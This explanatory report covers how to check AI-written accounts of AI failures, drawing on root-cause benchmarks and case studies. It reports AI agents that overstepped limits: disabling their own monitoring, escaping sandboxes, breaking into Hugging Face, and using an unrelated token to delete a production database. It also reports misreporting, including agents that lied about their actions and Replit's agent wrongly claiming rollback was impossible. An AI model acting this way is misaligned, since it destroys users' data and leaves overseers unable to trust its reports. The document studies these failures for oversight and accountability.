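# Independent verification of automated incident reconstructions in organisations running AI systems

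## What is an automated incident reconstruction, and what makes a check of it independent?

An automated incident reconstruction is an account of an AI failure written wholly or largely by software, today usually a language model. It sets out what happened, in what order and why. Engineers have long written such accounts by hand, and software companies call them postmortems. The core of a postmortem is root cause analysis, the search for the conditions that produced a failure and whose removal would have prevented it. A language model can write a fluent postmortem in a minute, but the fluency is not evidence that the account is right. Independent verification means testing a reconstruction with evidence, methods or people that do not depend on the system that failed or on the one that wrote the account.

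An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system, or a service that uses one, caused or nearly caused harm or acted outside its permitted scope. Published definitions are narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) counts events that involve an AI agent and directly or indirectly cause harm. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The paper quotes the OECD definition, which lists the harms that qualify (to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment) and calls an event that could plausibly lead to one a hazard. On 16 October 2026, three US security and standards agencies used the term "control incident" for significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight, according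 to The Vanguard USA's report *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and damages nothing, the event is at most a hazard under the OECD definition but can be an incident under the American one.

### From logs to narrative

A reconstruction starts with collecting records. The main one is the transcript, which stores the inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results from one agent's run. The reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought. Scaffolding is the code around the model that assembles prompts, passes commands to tools and filters what comes back. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log each of these components separately, because the fault may lie in how they interact. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding did not pass on all the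 error messages.

The investigator, human or software, then merges the records into one timeline using timestamps and session identifiers, and links causes to effects. For this step, Ezell and colleagues borrow the chain of causes from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. System factors, such as training data or a badly worded standing instruction, make an agent prone to fail. Contextual factors, such as an ambiguous task or a web page with malicious text, trigger the failure. The causes closest to the event are what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks an input, misreads it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan wrongly. The framework yields hypotheses, which the investigator still has to test before the last step, writing the narrative.

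Logically, the timeline comes before the root cause, but software need not follow that order. *How we optimized LLM use for cost, quality, and safety* (Le, Pieper and McGarvey, 2024) describes an early tool for drafting postmortems at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The tool fed incident metadata and the responders' chat messages to several language models, with separate instructions for each section. Running the sections in parallel cut the time for a full draft from over 12 minutes to under one, but the models drafted "Root Cause" at the same time as "What Happened", without a finished timeline to work from.

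When the team compared drafts with human postmortems of the same incidents, the software did well at recalling exact events that the logs supported. People did better at describing the technical infrastructure and explaining how to prevent a repeat. Some drafts relied on outdated chat messages, such as an early statement that an incident affected all regions, which a later message had narrowed to customers in one region. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may well avoid this mistake. Datadog had also given the models no data about the infrastructure, so even a better model could not have derived causes from it, yet the sections on causes were as polished as the rest.

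### Who, or what, writes the account

Automated accounts come from three kinds of source, which differ in how close they are to the failure. One is a diagnosis tool, which reads another system's data, such as error logs, performance figures and recent code changes. Examples are Datadog's product and Ultrafast, a high-speed mode of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenAI wrote in October 2026 that its engineers use Ultrafast by default when something breaks because it lets them pursue several possible causes at once. It also said that Ultrafast cut investigations from hours to minutes, which is the company's own claim about its tool and concerns only speed.

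An analysis agent is an AI agent that investigators use to read and summarise evidence, often the transcripts of other agents. OpenAI's monitoring system includes investigative agents that read a model's full transcript to understand a sequence of actions and decide whether a person should step in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An analysis agent may be a copy of the model under investigation, or a closely related model.

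The failed system can also give its own account in answer to a single question, but this self-report can be false. In one case that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, an agent denied to its user something it had done (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A transcript includes whatever the agent wrote about its own conduct, so an analysis agent that summarises the transcript can repeat a false self-report in an account that looks like outside analysis.

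### Volume and speed

Organisations automate incident reconstruction because there is too much to read. In September 2026, the Axios news article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, an advanced model had taken steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, hijacking a website or escaping a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. The article's unnamed sources cautioned that some of the episodes came from tests in which a company tries to make its model misbehave, that the total includes failed attempts, and that most had caused no known harm. As far as anyone knows, then, most would not be incidents under the OECD's definition.

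The number is less surprising given that companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At that scale, a low rate of misconduct yields a large count. In adversarial experiments where it could not otherwise solve the task, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

Other outlets carried the figure, including Mother Jones, in *Rest assured* (2026), and Asianet Newsable, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Both took it from Axios, so the three articles amount to one report from anonymous sources. OpenAI's public statements support the scale of the work but don't confirm the count. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "petabytes of agent activity logs" when explaining why the review was slow. A later company statement, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI reveals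 new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, put the material at 50 petabytes, or about 50 million gigabytes, and the cost at more than $500,000 a day. At an ordinary reading speed of about 1,400 characters a minute, a person reading without pause would need 66 million years to finish it. OpenAI uses AI to sift the records but still expects the review to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*.

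Delay can harm other people. OpenAI's agents reached non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June 2026, but the company disclosed this only months later. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* attributed the delay to the amount of data. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of possible attacks, though a notice does not confirm a breach. Records also expire. Ezell and colleagues noted that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a policy violation.

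No human team could do the first pass through 50 petabytes of records, so there is a strong case for automating the search. The case for accepting the software's conclusions about a particular incident is weaker, because once the search has picked out one agent's run, the relevant records are a tiny fraction of that total and people can check the software's account against them.

### Four claims in one account

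Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to clear old entries from a test database, and the agent deletes the live customer database instead. When an engineer asks why, the agent answers that it lost its connection to the test database at 14:05, reconnected at 14:06 using the address in a configuration file, and deleted the tables at 14:07. The agent adds that the file wrongly gave the address of the live database, and that it was only trying to clear test data. This answer contains the four kinds of claim that a reconstruction may make.

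| Claim | In the agent's answer | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | It deleted the customer tables | The database server's own log; the state of the tables |
| In what order | Lost connection, reconnection, deletion | Timestamps from several systems, matched to one clock |
| From what cause | A wrong address in a file | The file's change history; reruns with the address corrected |
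| With what reasoning or aim | To clear test data | The chain of thought, compared with what the agent did then and does in reruns |

A deletion leaves a trace in the system it changed, so one good record can settle whether it happened. Establishing the order of events takes at least two records and clocks that agree. Establishing cause is harder, because a claim about cause is partly a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which no log of the actual run contains. For example, after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI knew what it had changed but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination.

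Evidence of an agent's reasoning and aims is even more limited. The chain of thought is the most direct record, but Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that it does not always match the process that produced the action. They use descriptions such as "misunderstood the request" to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot, in which an email with hidden instructions led the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public notices established what happened, but not whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them and complied anyway. The two faults would probably need different repairs.

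### Four kinds of independence

To check the agent's answer, the company with the missing database gives the transcript to a model from another developer, and that model agrees with the agent. This check has only independence of the analyst, meaning that a different person or model has judged the evidence. The second model read the same transcript, used the same method (reading) and was run for the same company. If the transcript lacks a warning that the database server issued, neither model can find it. The two models may also be less independent than they seem, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, a tendency known as correlated error. Their agreement is then weaker evidence.

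Records are independent if they did not come from, or pass through, the failed system or the author of the account. The engineer who set the agent up pulls the database server's log, which the agent could not edit. The log confirms the deletion at 14:07. It also shows that at 14:06 there was a warning that the connection led to the live database, a warning the agent left out of its answer. These records are independent of the agent, but the engineer reading them works for the company, chose the agent's permissions and has reason to prefer blaming a bad configuration file.

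To find out whether the file was to blame, the engineer needs a method with different weaknesses from the one that produced the account, because reading more logs will not show this. This is called independence of method. The engineer restores a copy of the system to its state at 14:05 and runs the agent ten times from there. Running a model many times from the same recorded point is called resampling, and it shows how often the agent acts in the same way. The engineer then corrects the address and runs the agent ten more times. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one suspected cause and keeps everything else the same. In six of the ten corrected runs, the agent fails to connect, finds the live database's password elsewhere and deletes the customer tables anyway, so the wrong address cannot be the whole explanation. The test still lacks other kinds of independence, because the same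 engineer designed it for the same employer and rebuilt the starting point from the agent's own transcript.

Finally, the company hires an outside auditor. A check is organisationally independent if the people doing it do not answer to the organisation whose system failed, and that organisation does not control what they ask or publish. This auditor receives only the transcript and the summary written by the other developer's model, and gives both to that same model. The audit therefore differs from the original check only in who conducts it.

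Real investigations mix these kinds. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company published its own reconstruction in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) stated that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to "validate our understanding" of what the models had done, which describes a check on an account the company already had. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, were to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings along with the terms of their engagement. Those terms matter because a reader cannot tell from an outside reviewer's name alone who chose the records or the questions.

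In November 2026, OpenAI announced a longer-term arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The arrangement's protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication, all of which bear on organisational independence. They also provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's own site.

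Working on site may be the only practical way to give outsiders access to sensitive records, but those records still come from the company under examination. Experiments have a similar limitation. Ezell and colleagues explain that an investigator may need the exact model version, its settings, the scaffolding code and access to the model itself to rerun an incident. Usually only the developer can supply these, and Ezell and colleagues judge that developers have poor incentives to share some of what their own analyses find.

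## How often do automated reconstructions find the right cause?

In one test published in 2026, the best automated setup identified the source of a software failure 90% of the time. In another, the best setup succeeded 3.5% of the time. The tests used different models, failures and definitions of a right answer. The first required only the name of the faulty service, while the second required the exact component and the type of fault on the first guess. Neither figure measures how often the whole account was right, including the steps from the cause to the visible damage.

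Researchers measure accuracy with benchmarks, which are collections of failures with known causes. Some teams break a working system on purpose and record what they broke, a method called fault injection. Others collect past incidents and treat the engineers' written explanation of each as the correct answer.

### OpenRCA and Who&When

OpenRCA, from 2025, is a common starting point for tests on software services. It contains 335 failures from three systems and more than 68 gigabytes of telemetry, the data that software emits as it runs. Telemetry includes logs, metrics (performance figures such as memory use) and traces, which follow one request from service to service. Depending on the question, the model has to work out when the failure began, which component caused it, or why. *EviRCA* (2026) describes OpenRCA's own agent as having a planner that decides what to examine and an executor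 that writes and runs Python code on the raw data. The two repeat this until they reach an answer. The design is flexible but expensive to run and unstable, because the model has to process large volumes of data over many steps.

Even strong models solve well under half of the OpenRCA cases, according to *DataTrace* (2026). Kim, Yun and Lee (2026) ran five models on the full set, 1,675 runs in all, and sorted the failures into 12 types. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), which reviews this work, the most common types persisted in both weaker and stronger models, and changing the prompts alone did not resolve them.

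Scores on OpenRCA are also hard to compare. OpsAgent trains on 60% of the benchmark's cases, which gives it an advantage over systems that have seen none. The reported scores for mABC and Flow-of-Action come from another team's attempt to reproduce them, and neither system estimates when the failure began. Average scores can mislead even when all systems are tested under the same rules. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when an engineer picks the diagnosis method that did best on other software and applies it to a new system. The engineer would have picked the lower-scoring method on up to 5 of 11 systems, and the worst choice lowered the score by 24.8 percentage points. A company therefore can't infer its own tool's accuracy from a public ranking.

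Who&When covers failures that are closer to AI incidents. Its cases come from multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide up a task and pass messages to each other. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as reading the transcript of a run that ended in a wrong answer and finding the earliest step whose error ultimately made the run fail. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a model finds that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

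On the Who&When benchmark, every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) was markedly less accurate at identifying the step where the decisive mistake occurred than at identifying the agent that made it. This includes the paper's own method, which had the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark. Suppose a planner, a searcher and a writer produce a 30-step transcript, and the planner makes the decisive mistake at step 4. A model that picks the planner's message at step 19 has the right agent but the wrong step. A random guess would find the agent one time in three and the step one time in thirty.

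Successors to Who&When have tried more lenient and broader scoring. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds a score that accepts any step within a fixed distance of the correct one. This suits a tool meant to direct a person to the right part of a transcript. It is riskier in a finished account, where an answer two steps too late may name a consequence of the mistake as its cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses GPT-5.1 to grade each explanation from 1 to 10 on the stated reason and the suggested correct action. The ranking of the models barely changed when GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so it does not depend on one judge, though all three could make the same errors.

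### The right service, the wrong chain

A causal account should explain how a failure spread as well as which component failed. For example, if an online shop's payment service runs out of memory, the order service may time out waiting for a reply, which causes an error on the checkout page. A model that identifies the payment service has found the right component. But if it links the payment service directly to the checkout error, its account is wrong, and engineers who follow it will look for a connection that does not exist and leave the order service as fragile as before.

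*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most older datasets label the root cause but not the path from it to the symptom, so a model can score well by matching patterns. The new dataset uses injected faults, whose starting point is known, to reconstruct the path step by step. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites the main result from *OpenRCA 2.0*, that 76.0% of agents identified a correct root-cause service but only 61.5% followed a verified path.

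Lu and colleagues measured the same gap in more detail. They annotated the route each fault took in 500 injected failures in an application made of many small services. Nine agent frameworks (the scaffolding around a model) investigated every failure using Qwen3.5-Plus, and one framework repeated the investigations with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 5,000 runs. In each run, the agent had to name the faulty service and draw the chain of services through which the fault had spread.

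The researchers scored the chain twice with a measure called F1, which is twice the number of items that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the number of items in the prediction plus the number in the truth. Node F1 compares the services in the chain, and edge F1 compares the directed links between them. In the shop example, a model might list all three services but draw links from payment to checkout and from order to checkout. Its node F1 would be 1, but only one of its two links is correct, so its edge F1 would be 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5.

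| Framework and model | Right service named | Node F1 in those runs | Edge F1 in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| OpenRCA's agent, Qwen3.5-Plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The last two columns cover only the runs in which the agent named the right service. In those runs, no setup scored above 0.67 on the links. Switching from Qwen to Sonnet raised the share of correct services by 10.8 points but barely improved the chain, which is the agent's account of how the damage spread. The F1 figures are averages, so they do not give the share of accounts with a fully correct chain, but they do show that a right answer does not always come with a right explanation.

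Longer chains were harder for most setups. Claude Code running on Qwen found the right service in 89.5% of cases at a depth of two and 57.1% at a depth of five. Sonnet's accuracy did not decline steadily, which suggests that stronger models may partly avoid this drop on difficult incidents. General-purpose research and coding agents also beat every agent designed for root cause analysis, apparently because they could keep querying the data as they found new evidence. But persistence alone did not help, since failed runs were longer than successful ones among agents that investigated step by step.

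*DataTrace* reports a related problem in coding agents, citing a study called AgentLens. Depending on the model, 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached a correct fix through a chaotic or unverified process. AgentLens calls these "lucky passes", and a test that checks only the outcome scores them the same as any other pass.

### Errors inside the reasoning

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail at the reasoning itself or at the surrounding work of handling data and writing code. The researchers removed most of the surrounding work by using standard statistical methods to turn raw telemetry into a list of alerts and by building a map of which services call each other and which machines host them. Six open models, from 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, then had to propose three ranked explanations. Each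 gave a location, a type of fault, a path through the map and a written justification.

The models worked in up to three ways. In "straight-shot", the model received everything at once and answered in a single pass. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up on the map. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan and revised it along the way. The team ran 48,000 scenarios based on 152 faults in one system and 148 in another, which came from OpenRCA.

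On the first and smaller system, the best setup identified both the location and the type of fault on its first guess in 31% of scenarios, and within three guesses in 36%. On the OpenRCA system, the best figures were 3.5% and 8.8%. These results are well above chance (about 0.1% for a first guess on the OpenRCA system), but too low for engineers to rely on. Giving the models more freedom to investigate often did not raise accuracy, and it made the smallest models less accurate. Withholding the traces usually improved the answers, because the models gave too much weight to call relationships and too little to other signals.

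When Llama 3.3 used ReAct on the OpenRCA system, its first explanation contained a valid path 54% of the time but had the right location and fault type only 0.3% of the time. A path was valid if the system map allowed it, whether or not the fault had taken it. An engineer who checked only that each explanation fitted the system's architecture would therefore have accepted far more wrong explanations than right ones.

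To describe the errors, the researchers read samples of the models' reasoning and built a list of 16 failures over several rounds.

| Group | Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | The model cites an alert or log entry that does not exist |
| General | Temporal misordering | The supposed cause comes after its effect |
| General | Spurious causal attribution | Neither the alerts nor the map supports the claimed link |
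| General | Evidential insufficiency | The evidence is too weak or unspecific for the claim |
| General | Anchoring bias | The model settles early on one explanation and neglects others |
| General | Invalid inference | The argument contains a logical fallacy |
| General | Internal contradiction | Two statements in the same analysis cannot both be true |
| Diagnostic | Metric interpretation error | The model misreads a measurement, such as a rise as a fall |
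| Diagnostic | Confused provenance | The model blames the component that shows the symptom |
| Diagnostic | Unjustified specificity | The model blames one copy of a service with no evidence that singles it out |
| Diagnostic | Arbitrary evidence selection | The model picks evidence with no systematic priority |
| Procedural | Failure to update | A claim survives later evidence against it |
| Procedural | Role confusion | The model treats an imagined tool result as a real one |
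| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Circular guessing blocks the analysis |
| Procedural | Repetition | The model repeats its plan and makes no progress |
| Procedural | Arithmetic error | A wrong calculation affects the interpretation |

Some of these errors are easy to test for. If an account attributes an outage that began at 10:09 to a memory shortage that began at 10:12, the two timestamps are enough to reject it. A spurious causal link is harder to catch. An account may attribute a service's delay to a slow disk on another machine, and both the delay and the slow disk may be real. To find the error, a reader has to know whether the service ever used that disk.

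GPT-5 applied the list to 3,073 of the models' analyses. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of its annotated analyses and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. This is reassuring, though 30 is a small sample. GPT-5 found an average of four to six failures per analysis. Failures in the first four rows of the table, which concern the support for a single explanation, were the most widespread.

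Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary selection of evidence and failure to update were the failures most clearly associated with wrong answers. When one of them was present, a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points less likely. This correlation may not be causal, because a hard incident may produce both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Two other failures, confused provenance and insufficient evidence, were associated with more correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the design of the task, in which a model that had found the cause on its first guess still had to supply two more and often added weak ones.

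The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. But newer models still make the same kinds of errors. Lu and colleagues examined 50 wrong diagnoses by Sonnet 4.6 and found that in 86% it had misread the telemetry, for example by reversing which service had called which. In 54% it had never tested the link it claimed. A reader who sees only the finished account cannot tell which links were tested. When the researchers added automatic checks for some of these faults, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 points, depending on the setup.

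### A wrong answer with a high score

Many organisations would use a language model on written incident reports, which often contain context that telemetry lacks. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause or the remedy, had GPT-4.1 condense the rest, and asked eight models to supply the cause and the remedy.

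Scoring thousands of free-text answers by hand is slow, so the researchers followed earlier work and used four automatic measures. Three of them (BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR) count words and phrases that the answer shares with the reference. The fourth, BERTScore, compares a language model's numerical representations of the words, so a paraphrase can also raise the score.

An outage on 18 July 2022 shows how these measures go wrong. For five and a half hours, Google's customers could not attach files to their support cases. The published cause was a configuration change in the Global Service Load Balancer, the system that distributes traffic, which made the file upload service inaccessible. The model's answer was "a failure in the file upload functionality", probably due to "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". This repeated the symptom given in the summary and added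 a guess at the cause. The proposed remedy was no more specific: finding the root cause, fixing the upload function, informing users and holding a review.

The answer still received high scores. A simple word count shows how that can happen. The model's answer contains ten of the reference explanation's 23 words ("file", "upload", "service", "due", "to", "a", "in", "the", "users" and "files"), none of which identifies what went wrong. The correct answer "load balancer configuration change" contains only four of the 23, so a measure based on the share of reference words in an answer would rank it below the wrong one. The real measures are more elaborate, but Tran and colleagues found the same weakness in them. Explanations of incidents tend to have the form "A happened due to B", where A is the visible effect. A is already in the incident report, so a model that repeats it gets a higher score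 even if B is wrong.

The researchers therefore checked 375 answers by hand, taking three models' answers for 25 incidents from each provider. They judged 99 of the stated causes correct, or 26.4%. Of those, only seven matched the reference precisely, 90 lacked important detail, and two contained factual errors. Each of the three models gave 32 to 34 correct answers out of 125. The average BERTScore for the models' top answers was between 77 and 83 out of 100 for all eight models and all five providers. Someone who mistook such a score for the percentage of correct answers would overestimate accuracy about threefold.

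The models failed partly because the task left out evidence they needed. The condensed report on the Google outage did not mention a configuration change or a load balancer, so the models could not have established the cause from it. Datadog's early postmortem tool had the same problem. The right response would have been to say that the evidence was insufficient. The models did so in only 16 of the 375 cases, and the researchers counted those answers as incorrect. Tuning a model to do well under such a scoring scheme would teach it to guess.

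### Scoring the answer and the argument separately

In *JustDiag!*, Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a diagnosis system that can leave a case open, and they graded its answers separately from the support for them. They tested it on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. Each incident came with performance metrics and a narrative by the engineers. The researchers call the narrative a "silver" reference because it is not established truth.

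JustDiag breaks each of several competing hypotheses into claims that the telemetry can support or contradict. Specialist agents gather evidence and judge each claim to be supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. A coordinating agent then ranks the hypotheses by adding up the support and subtracting the contradictions. The resulting scores should not be read as probabilities. The system marks the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled, depending on what remains uncertain. The final record keeps the surviving alternatives, the conflicts between findings and hypotheses, and the checks that could distinguish between the remaining explanations.

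A second model, GPT-5.4, graded the results. The outcome score compares the diagnosis with the engineers' narrative. The process score covers the recorded justification, including whether findings rest on evidence, how the system handled alternatives and contradictions, and whether it disclosed uncertainty. To isolate the effect of the structured justification, the researchers also ran the same system without it as a control.

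JustDiag scored 57.7 on outcome and 50.5 on process, against 51.0 and 44.0 for the control. Two older systems, RCAgent and Flow-of-Action, scored 44.3 and 42.8 on outcome but under 10 on process. Their gap with JustDiag on process needs some caution, because the process score rewards the kind of record JustDiag was designed to produce. The comparison with the control is fairer, but JustDiag led by under seven points on both scores, across 66 incidents judged by one language model.

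In a smaller experiment on ten of the incidents, the researchers removed the part of the system that ties findings to evidence. The process score dropped from 53.8 to 35.4, while the outcome score fell only from 53.6 to 49.1. The two scores need to be separate because the system could lose the links between its conclusions and the data and still write diagnoses that looked nearly as good. Ten incidents are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but Lu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a much larger sample.

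The seventh incident in the set shows the benefit of leaving a case open. A surge of network connections had coincided with heavy system load and storage trouble. The control marked the case as resolved and attributed it to a saturated disk. JustDiag marked it as stalled. Its leading explanation was that the connections had overwhelmed the application, but it kept two alternatives and recommended a further check to distinguish between them. Bi and colleagues argue that closing the case would have been premature, because the storage symptoms were real but did not exclude the other explanations. An engineer given the control's account might have replaced a disk, while JustDiag's account would have led to another test. For some causes, that means rerunning the incident with one condition changed.

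Even so, JustDiag and the control left few cases open. The control marked 65 of the 66 cases as resolved. JustDiag marked 61 as resolved and three as stalled, although its average outcome score was below 60. The scores aren't percentages of correct answers, but a system with that average should probably have reported uncertainty more often.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests involve only one fault at a time, but in practice several can occur at once. Riddell and colleagues gave their models only alerts from a single known fault, and when preparing one of their datasets, they discarded injected faults that overlapped in time.

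The reference answers can also lack detail. *CloudIR-Bench* attributes worldwide delays in Gmail delivery in April 2022 to a configuration change that "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic", but does not specify which setting changed or why that slowed delivery. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that companies decide what to disclose and may leave out contributing causes. A model that matches a company's account may therefore be reproducing an incomplete explanation. The reports are also public, so some models may have read them in training, although the low scores suggest that this did not help much.

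AI agents also differ from services that run out of memory in that their transcripts contain accounts of their own behaviour, whereas the telemetry in these benchmarks comes from monitoring software. Who&When and its successors use agent transcripts, but their cases are tasks that ended in a wrong answer. They test whether a model can find the mistaken step, not how well it can infer what an agent was trying to do when it broke a rule.

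Finally, the benchmarks include few incidents whose cause was never settled. Fault injection cannot produce one, because the researchers know what they broke. Collections of past incidents tend to exclude them. Tran and colleagues found that many public reports said only that the problem was over, and they screened out reports without a usable explanation or remedy. They dropped three companies, CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud, because most of their reports lacked enough detail. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update would be just as hard to include, since it gives no single cause to score against. The published accuracy figures therefore come mostly from incidents that had already been explained, and may be too optimistic for those still in dispute.

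## Can an AI system explain its own failure?

The quickest way to get an account of an AI failure is to ask the system that failed. A language model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, by producing a continuation that fits the transcript and the new question at the end. The answer still reads like testimony, because it is in the first person and often includes an apology.

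A very large number of arithmetic operations inside the model produced the earlier action, such as a delete command. The transcript contains the command and perhaps some reasoning text, but not the operations. When the same model rereads the transcript, it repeats much of the original computation, so its answer could in principle draw on some trace of the original cause. But it may instead infer a likely motive from the transcript, as an outsider would, and the reader cannot tell which kind of answer the model has given.

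A developer who asks an AI system why it did something may be asking a different model from the one that acted, because the system can switch models during a task. In August 2026, Anthropic's software flagged a developer's script as risky and switched the session mid-task from Claude Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

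People also misreport their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. "It turns out Replit was wrong", he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced.

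Checking the agent's statement about rollback took no expertise in AI. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses "any database changes", and the guide was a better source on the platform's features than the agent. Even so, California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported the lack of a rollback as fact, while also citing Replit's chief executive as saying that the company had backups. If Lemkin had believed the agent for longer, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

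The agent also offered a motive, and Tom's Hardware quoted it as admitting that it had "panicked". Lemkin could test the agent's statement about the rollback by trying it, but he had no similar way to check whether the agent had panicked. People often explain rash acts by saying they panicked, so a model is likely to produce the word after a rash act, whatever went on inside it.

### A confession in print

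A case from April 2026 shows how an AI system's account of its own failure can become the public explanation. Jer Crane runs PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in staging, the environment where developers try out changes. The agent hit a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

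Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, reported that when he asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation and had "violated every principle" it had been given. Crane described this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing", not speculation about how agents fail. His post contains no reasoning text from before the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* took its headline from the agent's answer.

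Railway named other causes. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account because the page for creating tokens did not make the narrower options obvious. A deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the same deletion through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway knew about this difference. One of its employees explained it in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April.

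None of this appears in the part of the agent's answer that Crane published. Crane saw much of it, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted that he blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. But he was wrong to believe that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. Railway later restored all the data and said the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Railway has an interest in how the events are described, but it also changed its interface to delay every deletion by 48 hours, a repair that works whether the agent guessed, misread something or ignored a rule.

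A company that accepted the confession as the root cause would probably have added another instruction not to guess, although the agent already had instructions like that. The press still prints such answers. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quoted the agent's explanation, "my own carelessness", in its headline.

### Asking a model why

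To check whether a model's explanation is true, researchers need to know the actual cause. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this by planting the cause themselves. They asked three open models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each question had an expected item that almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists.

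The researchers then inserted a sentence, or hint, into the model's chain of thought, and the model continued as if the sentence were its own. A "plausible" hint gave a mild reason to leave the item out, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. An "extreme" hint gave hatred of humans as the reason. Each model answered every question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each type. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?"

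| Model | Expected item listed, no hint | With extreme hint | With plausible hint | Extreme hint disclosed | Plausible hint disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
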